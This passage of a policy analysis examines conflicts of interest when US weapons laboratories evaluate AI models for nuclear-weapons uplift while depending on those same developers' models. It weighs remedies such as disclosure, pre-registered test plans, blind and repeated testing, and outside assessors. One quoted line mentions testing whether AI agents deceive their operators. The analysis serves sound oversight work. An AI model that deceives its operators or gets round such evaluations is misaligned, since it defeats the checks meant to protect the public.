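An MOU can therefore start a close relationship without anyone reviewing it for conflicts. Any later project agreement would be subject to the checks that apply to its legal form. DOE could review each agreement separately without considering how much the laboratories depended on a developer overall.

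Paid work for a developer is the arrangement most likely to bias a laboratory's test of its model. Under the FAR, a laboratory's sponsoring agreement must state whether it may work for organizations other than its sponsor and, if so, on what terms. DOE usually requires that the work fit the laboratory's mission, not disrupt DOE's own programmes, not compete directly with private companies and not create a future burden for the department. A project could meet all four conditions and still bias a test, because a laboratory paid by a developer to evaluate its model would be in much the same position as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired.

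In a similar example in the FAR, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not consult for any of the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards. NNSA does not license AI models, so the example does not apply directly, but the same reasoning would support keeping a laboratory's testers from doing paid work for the developers.

In a software purchase, the rules mainly guard against a seller that has gained an unfair advantage or cannot give impartial advice. They do not cover the risk that a buyer will come to rely on the product and later judge it too kindly. The January 2025 proposal would narrow the checks on sellers by exempting subcontracts for commercial products and services, which would include most AI purchases by a laboratory's contractor. The proposed rules would still apply if DOE itself bought a commercial AI service above a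 minimum price.

Gifts fall under separate rules. The law that created DOE lets the Secretary accept gifts of property to help the department's work but does not mention services, so whether DOE can accept a free AI subscription could depend on whether it counts as property. DOE's conduct rules for laboratory staff, listed in Lexaris' *48 CFR Part 970*, include a section on gratuities, which concerns favors that might appear intended to influence an employee's work. A developer that gave one tester a free subscription could cause a problem under that section. The section less clearly covers OpenAI's offer of free coding help to Genesis researchers, because the company made the offer publicly as part of DOE's own programme.

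### Rules for individual staff

DOE is stricter with individual laboratory employees. Under *970.0371-6 Incompatibility between regular duties and private interests*, a contractor must not let employees make or influence decisions that affect the government's interest if their personal concern in the matter may be incompatible with that interest. In an example close to AI testing, a laboratory must not assign an employee to prepare a technical evaluation of another organization's work for DOE if the employee has a private interest in that organization, such as a job there or a significant financial stake.

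A scientist with a large holding of Anthropic shares should therefore not evaluate Claude for NNSA. This conflict became more likely to arise in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly and any laboratory employee could buy them. The rule does not give a dollar figure for a "significant" interest, so the laboratory has to set a limit or judge each case.

DOE has no general ban on second jobs, according to the rule's text as republished by the website CustomsMobile. But an employee may not take outside work that interferes with their duties, appears to create a conflict of interest, or appears to expose DOE or the contractor to public criticism or embarrassment. A tester who advised OpenAI on weekends would almost certainly break this rule because of how the work would look, even if the advice had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

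*970.0371-8 Employee disclosure concerning other employment services* also requires employees to file a statement with their contractor disclosing outside work that draws on information from their own field. DOE therefore relies on the contractor to notice when an employee who tests AI models also works for an AI developer.

The rules are weaker on moves to industry. A laboratory scientist negotiating for a job at Google DeepMind does not yet work there, so the examples about existing employment may not apply. The broader rule about personal concerns should still keep that scientist from testing Gemini if the laboratory knows about the negotiations. Once the scientist leaves the laboratory, DOE's rules on the conduct of current staff no longer apply, but the duty to protect classified information still does.

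Federal officials face tighter restrictions because criminal law applies to them. They may not take part in a particular matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. After they leave, the law limits their contacts with the government on behalf of a new employer and permanently bars them from representing it in particular matters involving specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially. These restrictions would not by themselves have prevented Jill Hruby, the former NNSA administrator, from joining Anthropic's advisory council. Jason Pruet's move from Los Alamos to OpenAI was different because most laboratory staff are contractor employees, whom the criminal restrictions on former federal officials generally do not cover.

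### One laboratory, two groups

Suppose one group at a weapons laboratory tests a developer's model for NNSA while another group uses the same model for free under the Genesis Mission. Suppose also that none of the testers uses the model in their own research, holds shares in the developer or wants a job there.

The rules on individual staff would probably permit this arrangement, since no tester has a private interest in the result. The rules on the laboratory as an organization are harder to satisfy. The laboratory's duty to be free of conflicts applies to the whole center, so putting the groups in different buildings does not remove the second group's interest. The January 2025 proposal's definition of impaired objectivity covers "financial or other interests" and any case where objectivity "is or might be otherwise impaired". Free use of a valuable model could meet that definition even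 without evidence that a tester had changed a finding.

But a contracting officer could reasonably disagree. The proposal's examples mostly involve contractors that judge their own products or work for clients with competing interests, and this laboratory is only a user of the model. The proposal also warns officers against disqualifying a contractor on "mere innuendo and supposition". The free service is documented, but an officer might consider its effect on the testers too speculative, particularly if the second group could easily switch to another model.

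Timing is another difficulty, because contracting officers usually look for conflicts when they award a contract or place an order, and the laboratory's operating contract was in force long before the free service began. DOE's conflict clause requires disclosure when the facts change, and the January 2025 proposal would set a five-day deadline. Disclosure would add little here, because DOE arranged the programme through which the second group got the model.

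The proposal offers several responses if the officer finds a conflict. The laboratory could keep managers who need the model from influencing the test, or an organization without the conflict could do that part of the work. A barrier to sharing information would help less, because the main danger is a manager's influence over the finding. The officer could also accept the risk that remained after these steps if it was small or if NNSA had enough oversight. NNSA would have a strong argument for accepting it, since few other organizations could do the test.

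Small changes to the facts bring different rules into play:

| Change to the case | Rule that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None: the second group has free use | FFRDC duty; impaired objectivity | DOE should consider the conflict but may accept the risk |
| A tester owns a large stake in the developer | DOE's rule on private interests | The laboratory must assign someone else |
| A tester has a weekend job with the developer | Outside employment and disclosure | The tester must disclose the job and probably give it up |
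| The developer pays the laboratory for the test | Limits on outside work; impaired objectivity | A much stronger conflict, which DOE would find harder to accept |
| The developer helps to design a test that NNSA will use to choose a supplier | Biased ground rules | The developer may have to stay out of the competition |
| The Secretary of Energy wants the model for Genesis | None of these rules | No formal conflict |

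Oddly, under the rules in the table, a tester with a modest weekend job at the developer would probably have to choose between the job and the test, while a laboratory that relied on the same developer for years of research might need only DOE's agreement.

### When the sponsor wants both

Purchasing rules are written for cases where the government wants honest advice and a contractor may have a reason to distort it. In the laboratories' AI testing, the agency that receives the advice also wants to adopt the product. The rules may therefore not cover the agency's own conflict of interest.

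The wording of the duties partly answers this objection. An FFRDC must operate "in the public interest", which is wider than its sponsor's interest. The rule on impaired objectivity covers advice to "the Government", which includes the President and Congress as well as DOE. A laboratory that softened a finding because NNSA wanted to deploy a model would therefore breach its duty of objectivity, even if NNSA was pleased with the result.

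The objection is much stronger about enforcement. DOE receives the laboratory's disclosures, decides whether a conflict exists, accepts or rejects the risk, and reviews the laboratory's objectivity before renewing its sponsorship. The agency head or a senior delegate can also waive the general rules if applying them would not be in the government's interest. The waiver must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, but the agency only has to keep it in the contract file.

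In ordinary purchasing, companies that lose a contract help enforce the rules by challenging the award. NNSA can assign a test to its own laboratories without a competition, so there is no losing bidder to complain. A developer might object if it lost a sale because of a biased test, but would have no reason to object to a test that was too lenient. The people at risk from a lenient test would probably not know the test had happened.

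Ethics laws cover officials who could gain personally, for example through shares or a future job. They do not treat an official's enthusiasm for a programme as a conflict. A Secretary of Energy who owns no AI shares can oversee both the testing and the Genesis Mission without breaking these laws. Congress often gives one agency conflicting aims, and it had to pass a new law to separate those of the Atomic Energy Commission.

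Some outside checks exist. GAO can audit DOE's programmes, and DOE's inspector general has legal protections against interference by the Secretary. DOE's contract rules also give laboratory employees whistleblower protection, so a tester who believed a manager had softened a finding could report it, using cleared channels if it was classified. These checks depend on someone noticing a problem and raising it, which might not happen if a test ended too early or NNSA never ordered one.

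## Ways to separate or check the two roles

DOE could adopt most of the remedies without a new law. The easiest ones only disclose a laboratory's interest in a model, while the hardest assign the testing to someone who has no such interest. NNSA does not appear to have adopted any of them for its AI tests. The main obstacle to the harder remedies is a shortage of qualified people. Checking a model's answers for weapons knowledge requires permission to see weapons data and the expertise to understand it, and most people who have both work for the weapons laboratories or used to.

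### Disclosing partnerships alongside findings

A laboratory could attach a statement of its interests to every finding. The statement would list which of the developer's models the laboratory uses, for what sort of work and at what price, including any free or discounted access. It would also say whether the laboratory helped to build a safeguard under review, and whether anyone who handled the report owns shares in the developer or has discussed a job there.

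NNSA could borrow disclosure wording from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor's report would have to name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods. Other assessors, who would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, would have to report any material limit on their access. If nuclear findings reported access limits in the same way, readers could tell whether the developer had supplied a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

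Most of the statement could be public even if the finding is secret, and the laboratory could put any secret uses of the model in a classified annex. The public part would reveal that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models, which is already public, but nothing about how the models answered questions on weapons. Each statement would take a few hours of staff time.

Disclosure helps readers who can ask for another opinion, such as a congressional committee, but it does not change anyone's incentives, and NNSA's leaders already know about the partnerships and want them. It works better on private interests, because a scientist who has to report job talks with Google DeepMind will probably withdraw from testing Gemini without being asked.

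### Fixing the plan before the test

Medical researchers register the main measure of a clinical trial in advance so that they can't switch to a more flattering one later. A laboratory could likewise set out its plan for a nuclear-risk evaluation before testing begins. The plan would specify the baseline for measuring uplift, the number and variety of probes, the model versions, the threshold for concern, the deadline and the report's recipients. The laboratory would give a dated copy to an office with no part in the test, such as DOE's inspector general.

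In the earlier threshold example, a laboratory's own interest raised its threshold from 10% to 20%, so it passed a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous. If the plan already sets the threshold at 10%, the laboratory's managers would have to do one of two things to pass the model: change the plan, which leaves a record, or argue that the chance is below 10% despite the evidence in the transcripts. A plan that requires 100 probes also prevents a tester from stopping at 50.

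This costs little money but reduces flexibility. A new model may have unexpected abilities, and testers may think of the most revealing question only after testing has begun. They should therefore be free to add probes, as long as they label the additions and drop none of the planned ones. Thresholds sometimes need to change too, as Anthropic's did in its virology trial, and the plan would only require NNSA to explain why. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by requiring prospective assessors to submit their methods to the Commerce Department, along with a way to keep them up to date. An assessor that departed from its plan badly enough to impair its work would lose its licence.

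A fixed plan does not help if the people who want the model also write the plan, because they could choose the 20% threshold, or easy questions, at the start. Someone who has a clearance and does not need the model would have to approve the plan.

### Separate staff and reporting lines

A laboratory could assign testing to a group that takes no part in its partnerships with developers. The managers of those partnerships could correct factual errors in the group's reports but not edit the conclusions, and would have no say in the testers' pay or promotion. At Boeing, managers kept some influence over the pay of employees who did certification work even after Congress tightened the rules on that work. No one who helped build Anthropic's nuclear classifier would score it.

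The group would send each report to NNSA's counterterrorism office and the laboratory's director at the same time. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires assessors to submit their reports to the government and the developer simultaneously. This takes almost no extra effort, and it would keep a concern from being lost as it passes up through the laboratory's management.

Staffing is the greater difficulty. Each laboratory has a limited number of scientists who understand nuclear explosives, and those who never use a developer's models may be worse at finding out what the models can do. As a compromise, laboratories could rotate scientists through the testing group, with a gap of perhaps a year between using a developer's models and testing them.

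The testers and the users still have the same superiors: the laboratory's director, NNSA's administrator and the Secretary of Energy. A rule from the yearly warhead assessments would help. The testers would sign a letter that their superiors could comment on but not change, and the letter would go to the President. The Secretary could order this immediately, but a later Secretary could cancel the order, so a statute would be safer.

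### One laboratory testing what another uses

Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's warheads. NNSA could apply the same idea to AI by assigning the testing of each developer's models to the laboratory that relies on them least. Based on the public record, this would work best for Claude, which Los Alamos could test. Livermore planned to give Claude to its whole staff, while Los Alamos is not known to rely on it. Sandia would be a weaker choice for testing models on questions about nuclear explosives, because its engineers mostly design other parts of the weapon.

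No laboratory is a good match for OpenAI, because all three share its models on Venado. Google has also offered Gemini to staff across the national laboratories. To keep the option open, NNSA would have to exclude at least one design laboratory from each developer's deployments, which would deny that laboratory's scientists a useful tool. This would be contrary to the agency's plans.

Matching could also create a new bias. A laboratory that relied on OpenAI might judge Anthropic's models too harshly, especially if the two companies were competing for the same NNSA work. Both laboratories also answer to NNSA, so an exchange between them would not remove the risk of bias if NNSA wanted the models to pass.

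Blind testing would avoid some of these problems. Testers would question several models through the same interface without learning which was which until the scores were final. A scientist who doesn't know whose model gave an answer can't favour a preferred supplier. Testers may recognise a model by its style, so it would be easier to have a second scientist score the transcripts after someone has removed the names. The managers who write the final report would still know which model produced which results.

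### Repeating a sample of tests

A second team could receive a saved copy of the same model and repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. In Gujarat, engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings. If NNSA rechecked a random 20% of its evaluations, the chance of selecting at least one of k softened findings would be 1 − 0.8ᵏ, or 20% for one softened finding, 49% for three and 89% for ten.

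Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but NNSA may test only a few models a year, so NNSA would do better to recheck a random sample of transcripts from every evaluation. If the first team wrongly scored 10 of 200 transcripts as harmless, a second team that rescored a random 40 of the 200 would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of those 10.

Rescoring covers only the questions the first team asked, so the second team also needs to put its own questions to the model. In the earlier example, a team that stopped after 50 probes missed the danger 36% of the time. A second team with 50 different probes would cut that to 13%. If the second team were more skilled and succeeded on 4% of its probes instead of 2%, the chance of a miss would fall to about 5%. The gain would be smaller if both teams were weapons designers with the same habits, which is a reason to include specialists in AI red-teaming.

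A second team would use scarce cleared scientists and secure computing time, and might delay the finding until after the model's release. The teams will sometimes disagree in good faith, as Anthropic's chemistry experts did, and a manager who wanted the model could then choose the milder score, so NNSA would have to send both scores to whoever receives the finding.

### Moving the test outside DOE

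A tester outside DOE would not answer to a Secretary of Energy who is also responsible for the Genesis Mission. This is the only option that removes the sponsor's interest, and it would take the longest to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the methods for evaluating severe risks and a body of certified assessors "do not yet exist" and will probably take years to build.

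A new tester would also depend on DOE for access to restricted data, because a Top Secret clearance from another department does not by itself entitle anyone to see a weapon design. Expertise would be harder to get than clearance, since someone who has read a design may still be unable to tell whether a model's variation on it would work. An outside tester would probably have to hire former laboratory scientists, who might still feel loyal to the laboratories but would no longer need the model for their own research.

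In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff hold security clearances and inspect the sites where DOE makes and stores weapons materials. The board publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject them. It can't order DOE to do anything, and it deals with the safety of buildings and operations rather than AI. But it shows that an agency outside DOE can get the access it needs. A similar board for AI could review the laboratories' plans, transcripts and conclusions while leaving the laboratories to question the models.

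### Who else could judge the answers

A text that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would give the Commerce Department's testing center (then called CAISI) a nuclear role. Companies could make voluntary agreements with the center for classified or unclassified evaluations, including of nuclear and radiological threats. These agreements would not give the center access to DOE's files. The center is also short of money and has stopped publishing its safety reports. Commerce promotes American technology abroad, so it has its own reasons to want the models to succeed. The center could still be useful as half of a second team, with its staff eliciting answers from the models and DOE's scientists judging them.

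The National Security Agency (NSA) is better equipped. Executive Order 14409 assigns cyber benchmarking to the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency do this work for them. The latter has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA has secure computers and people who test models, and it is part of the Department of War, which has established procedures for giving its staff access to weapon design information. But the NSA does not design nuclear weapons. It has also reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos, so it too would be judging a supplier's products.

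Britain could supply expertise in both AI testing and nuclear weapons. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and its Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds the country's warheads. The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a mutual defence agreement since 1958. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment once caught an error that Sandia had missed. British designers could also check many of the models' answers against their own country's designs, without seeing American data.

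The two governments would have to decide whether their agreement covers tests of commercial AI models. The weapons establishment's access to American weapons data would not automatically extend to the institute's staff, so the two bodies would have to divide the work much as Anthropic and NNSA did. The United States might also be reluctant to let an ally hold the most sensitive findings about American products. Britain has its own interest in the companies, since its government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. Britain would make a good second team, but the United States is unlikely to rely on it alone.

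### The proposal for FFRDC assessors

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed another kind of outside tester. Under its plan, the Pentagon would designate FFRDCs as third-party assessors for the tests under Executive Order 14409. The article names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
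- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four centers have experience in AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies in charge of the benchmarking. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The article compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for checking the security of cloud services. It says an extra assessor would add time and expense, but that both would be manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

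The proposal concerns hacking ability, and none of the four centers designs nuclear weapons. They could still manage a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge, keep the records and check that the testers followed the plan. But they would need access from DOE and, most likely, people from the weapons laboratories to judge the model's answers.

The federation's claim that these centers "hold no stake" in the result is based on their not needing developers' money. The weapons laboratories do not need that money either, but they depend on developers for models. A center could likewise depend on OpenAI's models without receiving its money.

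The four candidate centers could end up in the same position. Their sponsor, the Pentagon, is eager to buy AI, and if the centers' engineers come to rely on one developer's products, they will have much the same interest as a physicist at Los Alamos. It would be safer to make the federation's claim a condition of the job, so that a center could serve as an assessor only if it disclosed its use of the developer's models and showed that it could easily do without them.

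NNSA could have one body assess a model and another decide what to do about it, as the proposal suggests. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies generally choose and pay their own assessors, as factories in Gujarat did, and NNSA should not copy that arrangement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under the Commerce Department. It would work alongside the department's testing center and could operate at a larger scale and recruit more easily. Congress could set up such a laboratory with no weapons program and no dependence on any developer. But its proposed tasks include helping American companies sell AI products abroad, so it would have a promotional mission from the start.

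### Bills that would enlarge DOE's role

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give DOE the most power. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

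Mandatory testing would remove one source of pressure on the testers, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh finding by keeping its next model out of the tests. The developer could still withhold early access or free service from the laboratories' researchers.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has weak safeguards for independent testing. DOE would arrange third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations" only "to the extent feasible". The bill does not bar people from testing models they use, or separate the testing programme from the department's work on adopting AI. The Secretary would report the test results to Congress every year, which is a better safeguard than reporting only inside the government. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending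 it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

An earlier bill combined the two roles more openly. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a plan for a single DOE programme that would develop and deploy AI and evaluate its risks, with $2.4 billion a year for five years. That bill is dead, but the bipartisan House bill for an NNSA evaluation programme, which reached the science committee in July 2026, would also leave testing with the agency that is adopting the models.

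*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would instead use the laboratories' knowledge to help set hazard levels for AI. DOE's national laboratories would set the levels with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of Commerce's testing center, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would require specific safeguards, much as DOE sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and buildings, to test whether the safeguards match the risk.

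The outline therefore separates setting a threshold from applying it. A laboratory that wanted to pass a particular model would find it harder to change a threshold that several agencies had published before the test. It could still press for a lenient scale at the start, though the other agencies might resist. The outline does not specify who would employ the examiners or how they would judge an answer that involves restricted data. If they asked the weapons laboratories for help, the laboratories' interest in the models would again be a concern. The outline has not yet been drafted as a bill for Congress to vote on.

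According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 also proposes a new testbed programme with the national laboratories and NIST among the participants. The proposal is part of the draft's section on research and development.

### Bills that would put testing elsewhere

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from that wider draft and introduced it on 23 July. The Act contains the most detailed rules on independence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations. Each would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding, and would lose its licence if a change compromised that independence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's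 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), GAO would report to Congress every year on the organizations' independence.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire a verifier, which would report on them at least every six months. It covers help with a nuclear weapon if that help is not publicly available and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier without security clearance could check whether an answer is public but not whether a secret part is right. It could subcontract that second check, and a weapons laboratory would be the natural choice. But subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier, so the Under Secretary might have to decide whether a laboratory that accepts free service from OpenAI is independent of the industry.

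The bill has two weaknesses as a model for nuclear testing. First, developers would choose their own verifiers, so a verifier that hoped to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill does at least forbid any financial interest between the two sides and any payment that depends on the result. Second, the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

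Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If NNSA found such a risk, it would have to persuade Commerce to act. That would slow the response, but it would leave the decision to someone who does not need the model for weapons work. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a co-sponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

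Other bills would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center. On 25 June, the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have a similar bill directing the center to develop voluntary testing standards. A bill posted on Senator Mark Warner's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before a model's public release.

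Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in October with a six-point framework, which has no legislative text. NIST would set the standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon "might be something where you need national security expertise", while an outside group might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Under that division, NNSA would probably still run the tests for nuclear risk.

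Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the bill might let the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) added that the draft would let the government stop unsafe releases and would override state AI laws. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits because they were worried about developers checking themselves. The letter does not discuss government testers that use the developers' products.

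By early December 2026, none of these proposals appears to have become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Which option deals with which distortion

In the table, "exposes" means that the option lets others see the interest but doesn't weaken it. "Limits" means that the option makes a distorted finding harder to produce or easier to catch. "Removes" means that the interest or habit no longer affects the test.

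| Distortion | Disclosure | Plan fixed in advance | Separate staff | Another laboratory tests | Second team repeats a sample | Tester outside DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access to the next model | Exposes | Limits | Limits | Removes only if that laboratory does not use the model | Limits | Removes only if the tester does not use the model |
| Habit and dependence from free service | Exposes | Limits | Limits | Removes only if that laboratory does not use the model | Limits | Removes only if the tester does not use the model |
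| A sponsor that wants adoption | Little effect | Limits | Little effect | Little effect | Limits, if the team is outside NNSA | Removes, unless the new sponsor wants the same |
| Hopes of a job with the developer | Exposes | Limits | Little effect | Little effect | Limits | Little effect |
| Judging a safeguard one helped to build | Exposes | Limits | Removes, if the builders take no part | Removes, if that laboratory did not help | Limits | Removes |
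| Habits that narrow the questions | Little effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits, if the team writes its own questions | Limits |
| Stopping the search too early | Little effect | Limits | Little effect | Little effect | Limits | Little effect |
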